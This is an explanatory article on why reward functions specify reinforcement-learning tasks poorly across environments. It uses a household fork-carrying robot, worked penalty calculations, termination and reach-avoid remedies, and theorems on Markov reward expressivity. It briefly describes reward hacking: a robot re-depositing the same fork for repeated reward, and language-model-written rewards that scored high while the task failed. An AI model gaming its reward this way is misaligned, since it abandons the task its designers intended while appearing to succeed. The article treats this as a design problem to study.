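# Reward functions and environment-independent task specification in reinforcement learning

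## What a reward function is and what environment independence asks of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns how to behave by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and the learner adjusts its behaviour to make the total it collects as large as possible. Engineers have trained game players, robot controllers and language models this way.

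A reward function drives the learning and is usually also the only description of the task that the learner gets. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argued that rewards drive learning very well but specify tasks rather badly. A reward function that produces the intended behaviour in one environment often fails to do so in another, and someone then has to find new reward values.

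### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

Suppose a household robot has to carry a clean fork from the dishwasher to a drawer. The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, whether it holds the fork, and whether it is touching a wall. In each state the robot can take certain actions, such as stepping forward, turning, or opening its gripper. The dynamics are the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. On dry tiles, for example, a step forward might succeed 99 times in 100. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

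The reward function assigns a number to each transition, for instance +1 when the fork lands in the drawer and 0 for everything else. In the standard model the reward is also Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A penalty for touching the wall is therefore the same for the tenth touch as for the first, unless the state includes a record of past touches.

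Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, and the return of a run is the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a fork that reaches the drawer on the third step is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and one that arrives on the sixth step is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The robot therefore gets a higher return for delivering the fork sooner, even though the reward function doesn't reward speed directly. A policy is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The learner is looking for the optimal policy, which is the one with the highest expected return.

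The states, actions and dynamics together make up the environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, likewise treats the task as a reward added on top of the environment, so one environment can have any number of tasks. The robot's kitchen is the same environment whether the job is putting forks away or mopping. Researchers differ on where the discount factor belongs. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) counts it as part of the environment, while other researchers leave it to the designer to choose along with the reward.

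### The reward and the task metric

The designer also judges the finished robot by a task metric, such as the share of forks that arrive in the drawer with no new marks on the walls. This metric can differ from the reward used in training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write such a metric as a function J that gives each policy a score, usually the average score of the runs the policy produces. If a learner is trained to maximise a different function, how well it does on J depends on how well that function matches J, even if the learner maximises it perfectly.

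Designers sometimes use the metric itself as the reward, but metrics are often sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 for anything else. A robot that starts out moving at random may almost never get a fork into a drawer, and until it does it has nothing to learn from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a dilemma for designers between rewards that are faithful to the task but too sparse to learn from and rewards that are easy to learn from but encourage something slightly different from the task.

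Designers usually respond with a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to speed up learning rather than measure the outcome, such as a small bonus for each step towards the drawer. Some forms of shaping provably leave the optimal policy unchanged, but Knox and colleagues warn that careless shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the learner can reach, without the designer noticing.

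Reward hacking occurs when a learner earns a high reward but fails the task the designer had in mind. For example, if a robot earns +1 each time a fork lands in the drawer, and the run does not end there, it could repeatedly take the same fork out and put it back. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common this is. Over 20 tasks for robot hands, 10.4% of the reward functions written by Eureka, a system that uses a language model to design rewards, led to high reward but a failed task. Another 21.2% gave no useful learning signal. The paper proposes a competing method, so its count may be biased against Eureka.

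The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking as the extreme case of a more ordinary failure, in which a reward tracks the task metric under normal conditions but diverges from it when conditions change. A designer who checks the robot in only one kitchen will not foresee this failure. The reward may be valid in that kitchen, meaning that the behaviour it makes optimal is also optimal by the task metric, without being valid in another.

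### The program analogy

Littman and colleagues treat describing a task as a kind of programming. The reward function is the program, the environment is the input, and the policy is the output. Reinforcement learning is the interpreter that runs the program on the input. They would like "the same program to work across all possible inputs".

Programmers expect other kinds of code to work on new inputs without being rewritten. A sorting routine that handled ten names correctly but needed editing for eleven would count as broken. A reward function whose wall penalty needs resetting whenever someone moves the sofa is broken in much the same way.

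A more usable standard than "all possible inputs" is that an environment-independent specification, left unchanged, makes the intended behaviour optimal in every environment the designer means it for. Taken literally, "all possible inputs" is too strong, since even a good sorting routine is meant for a limited range of inputs, and putting forks away means nothing in a house without forks. To be left unchanged, the reward function must also be defined in each of the intended environments. A list of numbers for positions on the floor of one kitchen is not defined in another, so a reward function for both has to refer to things they share, such as "touching a wall" or "fork in drawer".

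A later version of the analogy treats the reward function as the output of a compiler. In *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), the user writes the task in a special-purpose language, a compiler turns it into a reward function, and a standard learning algorithm produces the policy. Littman and colleagues similarly conclude that designers need an intermediate representation between the behaviour they want and the reward function. They propose geometric linear temporal logic (the GLTL of their title), a formal language for statements such as "avoid the wall until the fork is in the drawer".

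### Three difficulties with rewards as specifications

They accept that rewards are an excellent way to control a learner, but they object to using rewards to specify the task. Their first objection concerns units.

Rewards work best, on their account, when every action and outcome has a value in one consistent unit, such as time, money or energy. Suppose only the electricity used on the robot's trip matters. The designer then doesn't have to invent any values. A new house changes how many watt-hours each route uses, but the unit stays the same, so the same reward function will rank the new routes correctly.

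Scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork (both are the paper's examples) has no such price, so the designer has to make one up, and in practice picks whatever number makes the robot behave as intended. The second difficulty is that this number depends on the house in which the designer tested it, and may have to change when the environment does.

For example, suppose putting the fork in the drawer earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The robot can take a narrow passage and deliver the fork on its third step, but it will certainly scuff the wall on its second. It can also take a detour and deliver the fork on its sixth step without scuffing the wall, which is what the designer wants. If a scuff carries a penalty of c, the passage is worth 0.81 − 0.9c and the detour 0.59, so the detour is worth more when c is above about 0.24. The designer sets c to 0.3, and the trained robot takes the detour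 as intended.

Now suppose someone rearranges the furniture so that the clean detour takes twelve steps. The detour is worth only 0.31, while the passage, with a penalty of 0.3, is still worth 0.54, so the optimal policy is to scrape along the wall. Preventing this would require a penalty above 0.55, even though nothing about the walls or scuffs has changed. The penalty of 0.3 reflected the length of the six-step detour as much as a judgement about how bad scuffed paint is.

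Whether this counts as a failure depends on the task metric. If the owner would accept a scuff to save nine steps, then 0.3 is the right penalty and the robot is behaving correctly in both houses. The argument applies to tasks with strict priorities (never scuff the wall if there is a way round), and household tasks often have that form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a separate term, "constraint", for a requirement that must be met, and lists confusing rewards, metrics and constraints among the most common causes of bad research in the field.

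The third difficulty is finding the new numbers. The designer can work out the right penalty on paper in a problem this small, but in a realistic one usually has to pick a value, train the robot, look at what it does, and try again. Littman and colleagues point out that this may mean learning several times over in the target environment, which they think largely defeats the purpose of autonomous learning. A manufacturer with robots in a thousand homes, for example, does not want to send an engineer to each one to adjust the wall penalty.

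Littman and colleagues make this argument in a single paragraph with one small example. They say they have seen the same thing in large, natural problems, but they do not describe any. Other researchers supply some of the missing evidence. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes designers who correct a robot's behaviour in one environment and break it in another. When people wrote a separate reward for each environment and software combined the results, they took 51.4% less time on average than when they looked for one reward to serve all the environments. So a good part of the work seems to be making one reward function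 fit several environments.

None of this rules out an environment-independent reward. Littman and colleagues argue only that rewards are difficult to use in this way. *Tiered Reward* (2022) claims a class of reward functions that are independent of the environment and provably lead to Pareto-optimal behaviour, meaning that no alternative does better in one respect without doing worse in another. This guarantee is weaker than picking out the one behaviour a designer wanted.

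### What can change, and how badly

Between one house and the next, or one month and the next, several things can differ while the task stays the same:

- distances, as with the longer detour
- the layout, for instance a blocked doorway that removes a route altogether
- the dynamics in the everyday sense, such as a wet floor on which the same step sometimes ends in a slide
- the effects of the robot's own actions, after someone fits a stronger gripper and the old "grip" command bends the fork
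- new features, meaning things for which the designer never chose a number, like a glass table or a crawling child.

Mathematically, everything on this list except the new features is a change in the dynamics. New features pose a different problem, because leaving a term out of a reward function has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes this case in robots that meet types of terrain absent from the designer's training scenarios. Ratner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose designer worked in clear weather and never specified that it should slow down on a wet road.

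A change in the environment can rule out some penalties or all of them. After the furniture moved, 0.3 was no longer a valid penalty, but 0.6 was. A designer might instead set the penalty at 1, which gives the narrow passage a negative value, so the robot will take any clean detour, however long. That works as long as a clean detour exists. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that even the twelve-step detour carries a 50% chance of a scuff on the second step. The detour is still the only way to deliver the fork without marking the wall. But at this discount factor no penalty makes the robot choose it, because the penalty would have to be above 1.10 for the detour to beat the passage and below 0.70 for it to beat standing still beside the dishwasher, which earns 0.

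The designer could still get the right behaviour by rewarding the robot directly for entering the detour. But that writes the route into the reward, and the route will change in the next house. Littman and colleagues give a similar example, in which no penalty works once the chance of a slip rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

Abel and colleagues, including Littman, later proved general results that match the two degrees. Some tasks have a valid reward function in each of several environments but no single one that is valid in all of them, which is the retuning problem. For other tasks, there is an environment in which no Markov reward function works.

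## A small example in which no penalty gives the right behaviour

Littman and colleagues support their argument with an environment of five states, small enough to solve by hand. The learner chooses between two actions in the starting state. Action a₁ leads to a bad state, b₁, and then to the goal on the next step. Action a₂ normally also reaches the goal in two steps, through a harmless state, but with probability p the learner enters a different bad state, b₂, and stays there forever.

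For the household robot, a₁ could be going through a tight doorway where it always scrapes the frame, and a₂ could be crossing a wet floor where it sometimes slides under a table and jams. The task is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. That probability is 0 for a₁ and 1 − p for a₂, so a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

This task metric is strict. Delivering the fork after a single scrape counts as a complete failure, the same as staying under the table forever.

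### Which penalties work

Suppose the designer gives +1 for reaching the goal and −r for every step spent in a bad state. A robot that takes a₁ pays the penalty on its first step and collects the goal reward on its second, so the value of a₁ is

V(a₁) = γ − r

A robot that takes a₂ reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise pays r on every step for ever. The discounted sum of those payments, r + γr + γ²r + …, is r/(1 − γ). The value of a₂ is therefore

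V(a₂) = (1 − p)γ − p · r/(1 − γ)

Subtracting one from the other, a₂ is better when

r · (1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ

If p is below 1 − γ, the bracket is positive and the designer can divide by it:

r > pγ(1 − γ)/(1 − γ − p)

If p is 1 − γ or more, the left side is zero or negative for every penalty while the right side is positive, so no penalty works.

Littman and colleagues give two results, both for γ = 0.8. At p = 0.1 any penalty above 0.16 works, and at p = 0.3 no penalty works. The formula, which does not appear in their paper, reproduces both results and also covers values of p between 0.1 and 0.3.

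| Slip probability p | Penalty r that makes a₂ optimal (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 |
| 0.2 | none |
| 0.3 | none |

At p = 0.3, raising the penalty, which is the usual response to a robot that keeps scraping the door frame, makes matters worse because each unit of penalty lowers the value of a₁ by 1 and the value of a₂ by 1.5. With no penalty, a₁ is ahead by 0.8 to 0.56. With a penalty of 1 the values are −0.2 and −0.94, and with a penalty of 10 they are −9.2 and −14.44.

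A footnote in the paper gives the only way to get the right behaviour with a single number, which is to set r below −24/50. Bad states then carry a bonus of more than 0.48, and a₂ becomes optimal because the robot might get stuck in a bad state and keep collecting the bonus forever. The paper notes that this amounts to rewarding the robot for bumping into things. At exactly p = 0.2, even a bonus doesn't help, because r affects both actions equally and a₁ stays ahead by 0.16 whatever the value of r.

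Every slip probability p below 0.2 has a valid penalty, but no finite penalty is valid for all of them, because the required value grows without limit as p approaches 0.2. A penalty of 1 fails once p reaches about 0.172, and a penalty of 10 fails at about 0.197. A designer who doesn't know how wet the floor will be can cover more cases by choosing a larger penalty, but it will still fail for some slip probabilities just under 0.2.

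The limit of 0.2 on the slip probability p is 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a valid penalty exists only for p below 0.1, so even the paper's easy case no longer has a solution. With γ = 0.99, p has to be below 0.01. Designers often raise γ so that the learner takes distant consequences into account, but here that makes the robot harder to control with a penalty. The total penalty for being stuck is 5r at γ = 0.8 and 100r at γ = 0.99, while the penalty for the single scrape is r in both cases.

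### Visits and first visits

The return includes a state's reward on every visit, discounted each time, so the penalty affects the expected return only through the expected discounted number of visits to bad states. This number is 1 for a₁ and p/(1 − γ) for a₂, or 1.5 when p = 0.3 and γ = 0.8. The task, however, depends on the probability of at least one visit, which is 1 for a₁ and 0.3 for a₂. The two measures rank the actions in opposite orders, and a larger penalty only gives more weight to the wrong measure.

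Littman and colleagues also explain the failure this way. The expected number of visits is zero only when there is no chance of a visit, so if some route carried no risk, a large enough penalty would make the robot choose it. When every route carries some risk, the robot must choose between a certain single visit and a possible long stay, and the expected number of visits is then a poor guide to the chance of having none.

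A run is clean only if every step is clean. If each clean step scores 1 and each bad step scores 0, the product of the scores is 1 for a clean run and 0 for any other. A return does not match this because it is a sum, so later rewards still add to it after a bad step. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, note that an objective in product form does not directly suit standard algorithms, which expect rewards that add up.

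Counting visits is right for some tasks. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions system maintenance, where a machine can tolerate a certain number of visits to a hazardous condition. If every minute under the table added wear to the robot's motor, a penalty per step would describe the damage fairly well.

A common alternative to putting safety requirements in the reward is a constraint, where the learner maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost below a limit. If the cost is also a discounted count of bad steps, the constraint fails in the slip example just as a penalty does (this short calculation is not in any of these papers). At p = 0.3, a limit between 1 and 1.5 allows a₁ and forbids a₂. A higher limit allows both, and a₁ then earns more reward. No policy can meet a limit below 1.

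*A Lyapunov-based Approach* shows that the probability of ever visiting a hazardous region is at most the expected number of visits. A cap on expected visits is therefore safe but can be much too strict. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation to build a cost function for which meeting the cap guarantees a chosen limit on the probability of a violation, up to an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1, but notes that the two requirements are not equivalent. In the slip example, a cap that guarantees at most a 30% chance of a violation over ten steps would allow an average of 0.3 bad steps. Action a₂ has a 30% chance of a violation but averages 3 bad steps, so the cap would exclude it. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead constrains the probability that the whole run stays safe, and derives bounds that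 favour this over a cumulative cost in the trade-off between reward and safety. A direct limit of 30% on the probability of a violation would allow a₂ and exclude a₁.

### Whether it is really impossible

Littman and colleagues write that at p = 0.3 it has become "impossible to find a reward function" that gives the right incentives. This is true under their assumptions that both bad states get the same penalty, the discount factor is 0.8 and the run continues after a bad state. Relaxing any one of these assumptions makes a₂ optimal. The calculations that follow are not in the paper.

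Take separate penalties first, with r₁ for the door frame and r₂ for the table. Action a₂ is then better when

r₁ > pγ + p · r₂/(1 − γ)

With r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, this holds for every slip probability p below 1. These rewards are still Markov, so "impossible" is too strong if it refers to Markov rewards in general.

But to choose those numbers, the designer had to know that b₁ lies on the way to the goal and b₂ is a trap. If someone moves the table so that the robot can drive through b₂ and out the other side, a route that always passes through b₂ carries no penalty. These penalties work for only one floor plan, as does a reward for entering the detour.

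Lowering the discount factor also works up to a point. With γ = 0.5 the limit on p rises to 0.5, and at p = 0.3 any penalty above 0.375 makes a₂ optimal. The designer needs an upper bound on the slip probability to know how far to lower γ, and still has to set the penalty to match. A low γ also causes problems elsewhere. At γ = 0.5 a goal reached on the tenth step adds only about 0.002 to the expected return, while a 1% chance of getting stuck on the first step lowers it by 0.008 if the penalty is 0.4. A robot that could stand still for a reward of 0 would never set out. If γ is part of the environment, as Abel and colleagues treat it, the designer may not change it at all.

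Littman and colleagues have a repair of their own, which is to give the learner one bit of memory recording whether it has already entered a bad state. The penalty then applies only to the first encounter. This removes the limit at 0.2, because being stuck for ever now costs r instead of 5r. But if the rest of the reward stays as it was, a₂ is better only when

r > pγ/(1 − p)

The required penalty is about 0.34 at p = 0.3 and 7.2 at p = 0.9, so it still depends on the floor. The reason is that a₁ still collects the goal reward after its scrape. For the specification to be independent of p, the memory has to cancel that reward as well. The temporal-logic formula that Littman and colleagues propose for this task does so, since one bad state before the goal already counts as failure. (The paper says that the formula leads to a₁ whatever the value of p, evidently a misprint for a₂.)

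### Ending the run at the first bad state

The same effect is available without any logic. If the run ends at the first bad state, nothing that happens afterwards can add to the return or subtract from it. The value of a₁ becomes −r, since the robot never gets as far as the goal, and the value of a₂ becomes (1 − p)γ − pr. The difference between them is

V(a₂) − V(a₁) = (1 − p)(γ + r)

This is positive whenever p < 1 and r ≥ 0, so the designer doesn't need to know the slip probability and can leave out the penalty.

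*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) shows how to make ending the run part of the task rather than the environment. White lets the discount factor vary from one transition to another and sets it to 0 wherever the task should end. A real robot still exists after it hits a wall and can keep moving, but its later rewards are multiplied by zero. In one of White's examples, a taxi in a grid of streets has to predict its probability of hitting a wall, and the discount is 0 for any move that leaves the taxi where it was. A designer can write the same kind of rule for the fork robot, "discount 0 on any step into a bad state", without referring to a particular house.

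Of the repairs so far, this one carries over best. It needs only a way of recognising bad states, which the task requires anyway. *Tiered Reward*, from Littman's own group, rests on the same device. It treats goals and obstacles as absorbing, meaning the learner never leaves them, and requires that

r(obstacle) < r/(1 − γ) < r(goal)

where r is the reward for every other state. The middle term is the value of wandering around for ever. In the slip example a₂ reaches the goal more often than a₁ and a bad state less often, so any reward function that satisfies the inequality makes a₂ optimal.

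The inequality requires more than the right order of values. The same paper sampled 1000 reward functions for a standard small grid with a goal and a lava square, all of which ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava. For 90.5% of them, some other policy reached the goal sooner or more often than the optimal policy did, and entered the lava later or less often.

### When the distances change as well

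Both routes in the slip example take two steps, but when routes differ in length, having no penalty can give the wrong behaviour. Suppose that in another house one route reaches the goal on the second step with probability 0.7, and a longer one reaches it on the sixth step with probability 0.9. For this task, the robot should take the longer route. With γ = 0.8, no penalty, and runs that end at the first bad state, the short route has a value of 0.56 and the long one 0.29, so the robot takes the short one. If the slips happen on the first step, the penalty must be above 1.33 for the robot to choose the longer route, or above 2.41 if that route takes twelve steps instead of six. The designer therefore has to adjust the penalty to fit the house again.

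*Tiered Reward* doesn't settle this case either, because its guarantee allows both routes when one is faster and the other is more reliable. Discounting causes the problem. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) interprets a discounted learner as maximising its chance of reaching the target before it enters the bad set and before a random clock runs out. At γ = 0.8 the clock has a one in five chance of stopping at each step, so a long route is dangerous even if the floor is dry. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loss of value for slow but reliable success, and says that tuning γ alone cannot eliminate it. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general impossibility result of this kind for discounted rewards.

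When runs end at the first bad state, raising γ at least helps. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves that the discounted measure of whether a learner can reach a state approaches the true probability as γ goes to 1. A higher γ made things worse in the original slip example because it increased the total penalty for a long stay in a bad state, and no such stay is possible when the run ends there.

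At γ = 1 the mismatch disappears, because the two routes are worth 0.7 and 0.9, their probabilities of success. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this equality between value and probability to estimate how likely a robot is to complete its task safely under a given policy. A state in the target set has value 1, a state that violates a constraint has value 0, and any other state has the expected value of the next state. This rule does not refer to distances or slip probabilities.

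The rule requires every run to eventually reach either the target or a violation. If the robot can wander forever in a closed region, the equations may have several solutions, and a learner could settle on the wrong one. Discounting normally prevents this. As *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) points out for a related method, the usual guarantee that repeated updates converge no longer applies at γ = 1. Hoshino and Nakahira avoid the problem by setting a deadline. They make the target and the bad set absorbing, add the remaining time to the state, and prove that an ordinary sum of rewards then equals the probability of reaching the target safely in time. The designer has to choose the deadline, but an owner can specify one, such as "within ten minutes", without knowing the floor plan.

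A more common way to stop a robot from dawdling is to subtract some reward for every step, but this brings back the earlier problem. Suppose the robot gets 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per step, with no discounting, and the run ends at the first bad state. From thirty steps away, even a robot certain to reach the goal gets a total of 1 − 3 = −2. If a wall is one step away, the robot gets more reward by crashing into it, unless the crash penalty is above 1.9. From fifteen steps away, a crash penalty above 0.4 is enough to prevent this.

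*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) analyses this effect in general. Its measure of the required penalty depends on the size of the environment (the longest expected time to the end of a run) and on how much the learner's choices affect its chance of ending safely. In the paper's four-state example, with a cost of 1 per step, the penalty has to exceed 2 when actions always succeed. The required penalty grows without limit as the slip probability approaches 0.5, where the choice of action no longer affects safety. As a remedy, the learner estimates the penalty from its own value estimates during training. The same procedure can be used in new environments, but the robot has to train in each new house to find the penalty for that house.

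### Learning when any mistake ends the run

Ending the run is a long-standing technique in robotics, and *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) recommends it as a general method for handling constraints. The paper argues that an ideal policy never breaks a constraint, so the learner doesn't need to find out what to do after breaking one. But a learner is far from ideal at the start of training. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) tried strict termination on a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms, including ones on joint torques and foot contacts. The robot earned a total reward of zero. They attribute this to the robot getting no signal about how to recover, because every run ends once it enters a region where it violates some constraint.

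Their own method softens the rule so that a violation removes only a fraction of all future reward, and a larger violation removes more. On flat ground in simulation, it earned an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded the robot's torque limits 0.5% of the time. A competing method for constrained learning earned 593.2 and exceeded the limits 8% of the time. These results come from their own tests, averaged over four training runs, but the difference from zero is hard to dismiss.

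The softer rule loses some of the benefit of strict termination in the slip example. If a step in a bad state removes a fraction δ of future reward and there is no other penalty, a₁ is worth (1 − δ)γ and a₂ is worth (1 − p)γ, so a₂ is better only when p is below δ. Chane-Sane and colleagues set the maximum fraction to 1 for collisions and hard foot impacts, which amounts to strict termination for the worst violations. For their other constraints, they raise the maximum from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. With δ at 0.25, a slip probability of 0.3 makes a₁ optimal again.

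## What theorems say about one reward serving several environments

At a slip probability of 0.3, whether any reward function could work depended on what the designer was allowed to change. Abel and colleagues ask more generally whether a designer can always find a Markov reward function that captures the task she has in mind for an environment. In their setup, the designer, Alice, knows the environment completely, and the learner, Bob, maximises whatever reward she gives him.

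### Three definitions of a task

The answer could depend on what a task is, so they try three definitions:

- a set of acceptable policies: Alice divides the policies into good and bad, and every good policy must have a higher expected return than every bad one
- an ordering of policies: she ranks them, possibly leaving some pairs unranked, and the expected returns must follow her ranking
- an ordering of trajectories: she ranks runs of a fixed length, each a list of states and actions, and the returns of the runs must follow her ranking.

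An ordering of trajectories can express tasks such as "reach the drawer safely within thirty steps or, failing that, get to the kitchen door within twenty". When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the paper's standard version also requires those policies to have equal value.

For each definition, Abel and colleagues prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward function captures. In their main example, this remains true even if Alice can also choose the discount factor. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the result as if every finite environment had such a task, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, Alice can reward either action or both equally, and that covers every possible set of acceptable policies.

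### Why no reward makes a robot consistent

Suppose the fork robot has to pass two pillars on its way to the drawer. It can pass each one on the left or the right, and it reaches the next stretch of floor either way. The owner wants it to pass both on the same side, whether left or right. The state records only the robot's current position.

Let the rewards at the first pillar be x_L for left and x_R for right, and those at the second y_L and y_R. The four returns are

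left-left: x_L + γy_L
right-right: x_R + γy_R
left-right: x_L + γy_R
right-left: x_R + γy_L

The two consistent returns have the same sum as the two inconsistent ones, so the consistent policies cannot both be better than the inconsistent ones. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, each with a return of M, the other two returns add up to 2M. Neither can be more than M, so both equal M and all four policies are optimal. A robot that tosses a coin at each pillar earns an average of the four returns, so its policy is optimal too.

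The same thing happens on longer routes. In a Markov decision process, whether an action is optimal in a state does not depend on how the robot got there. If left and right are both optimal at every pillar, the robot can therefore combine them freely without losing reward. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that may choose any direction but should always move in the same one.

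The designer can easily reward the robot only for going left at both pillars. Rewarding it for taking the same side at both, whether left or right, requires memory. If the state also records which side the robot took at the first pillar, a reward of 1 for taking the same side at the second is enough.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each experimental setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function. The share that had one fell as the policies within a set became more different from each other. But designers rarely want a random set of policies, so these results are weak evidence of how often a real task has no reward function.

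### Finding a reward, or finding that there is none

When a reward function exists, Alice can compute it. For each policy, she calculates the expected discounted number of times Bob will take each action in each state. The policy's expected return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by its reward, so "policy A beats policy B" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. She then uses a linear program, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, to look for the rewards that separate good policies from bad ones by the largest margin. If the largest margin is zero, no reward function captures the task. In the pillar example, left-left beats left-right only if y_L is above y_R, and right-right beats right-left only if y_R is above y_L, so the program finds no solution.

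For a set of acceptable policies, Alice needs to compare the good policies only with the bad ones that differ from a good policy in a single state. Any other bad policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and it must become one of these single-state variants along the way.

The procedure takes polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the input. But the input includes a list of acceptable policies, or a ranking of policies, which can be enormous because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Alice also has to know the dynamics to compute the visit counts, and a manufacturer who had all this information for each of a thousand homes would have little need for reinforcement learning.

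### One reward for several environments

The same method extends to several environments that share their states and actions. Alice writes down the inequalities for each environment and solves them together. If one reward function captures the task in all of them, she finds it. Otherwise, she learns that none exists.

Abel and colleagues prove that a single reward function can fail to express a task across several environments, even when each environment has a valid reward function of its own. Their proof uses two environments, each of which can be pictured as a house with two rooms and a control panel with two buttons. A robot starts in a hallway and ends up in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. In the first house, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 sends it to the other room. In the second house, the buttons' effects are swapped. The task is to press button 1 in room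 1 and button 2 in room 2.

In the first house, a robot that does this ends up in room 1 and stays there, so a reward of 1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2 works. In the second house it ends up in room 2, so the rewards have to be swapped. If the reward depends only on the room, no single reward function works in both houses.

The example relies on the reward depending only on the state. Abel and colleagues "suspect" that similar cases exist when the reward can also depend on the action and the next state, but their example is not one, because a reward of 1 for pressing the correct button in each room, and 0 otherwise, works in both houses.

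A small example (not in the paper) shows that their suspicion is right for orderings of policies. The robot can wipe a counter at the start, which earns w. It then crosses a landing and reaches the drawer with probability q. There it can push the drawer shut, which earns c. Alice ranks doing both jobs first and doing neither last, and wants policies that do only one job to tie. The tie requires w = γ²qc. If q is 1 in one house and 0.5 in another, the same w and c can satisfy both equations only if w and c are both zero, and then doing both jobs is no better than doing neither. Letting the rewards depend on the next state doesn't help, because the steps that earn w and c are the same in both houses.

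Both examples keep the behaviour fixed while the environment changes. The owner of a fork robot instead wants the same result in every house, a fork in the drawer and no marks on the walls, and expects the robot to change its behaviour to get it. If the task in the two-room houses were to spend as much time as possible in room 1, a reward of 1 in room 1 would work in both houses, and the robot would press different buttons in each. Abel and colleagues conclude that "Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit" to design a suitable reward. That can be true when Alice states the task as a set of policies, but it doesn't follow when she states it as a result.

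### Goals as preferences over histories

The opposing view goes back to Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Reward Is Enough* (2021), by David Silver and colleagues, makes the related claim that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single numerical reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

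In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to find exactly what a goal must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They define a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) or between gambles over histories. This definition does not mention the environment. The environment only determines which histories are possible and how likely each one is under a given policy.

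They start with the four classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- *completeness*: given any two gambles, the owner prefers one or is indifferent between them
- *transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C
- *independence*: if she prefers A to B, she still does when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion
- *continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

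Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when each history can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the owner always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Suppose a clean delivery by the fork robot is worth 1 and no delivery is worth 0. To value a delivery with one scuff, the owner can ask herself what chance of a clean delivery, with no delivery otherwise, would be as good as a certain delivery with a scuff. She can answer without thinking about any particular house. If her answer is 60%, a scuffed delivery is worth 0.6. In the slip example, action a₁ is then worth 0.6 and a₂ is worth 1 − p, so the robot takes a₂ at p = 0.3 and a₁ at p = 0.5. Given her answer, she wants the robot to change routes this way. If she instead regards a scuffed delivery as worthless,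 its utility is 0 and a₂ is better for every p below 1, as the strict task metric requires.

A utility function over histories ranks policies correctly under any dynamics, provided it assigns a value to everything that appears in the new environment's histories. Shakerinava and colleagues list this independence from the environment's dynamics among the main advantages of specifying rewards through expected utility.

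The utility also gives a reward function directly. Bowling and colleagues let the reward for each step be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far:

r(step, history) = u(history with the step added) − u(history)

When these rewards are added up without discounting, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. But the reward now depends on the past. Putting the fork in the drawer earns 1 if the robot has not touched a wall and 0.6 if it has. In general, a learner might have to remember everything that has happened. Problems arise when the designer replaces this history-dependent reward with a single number for each step, regardless of what came before.

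### When numbers for single steps are enough

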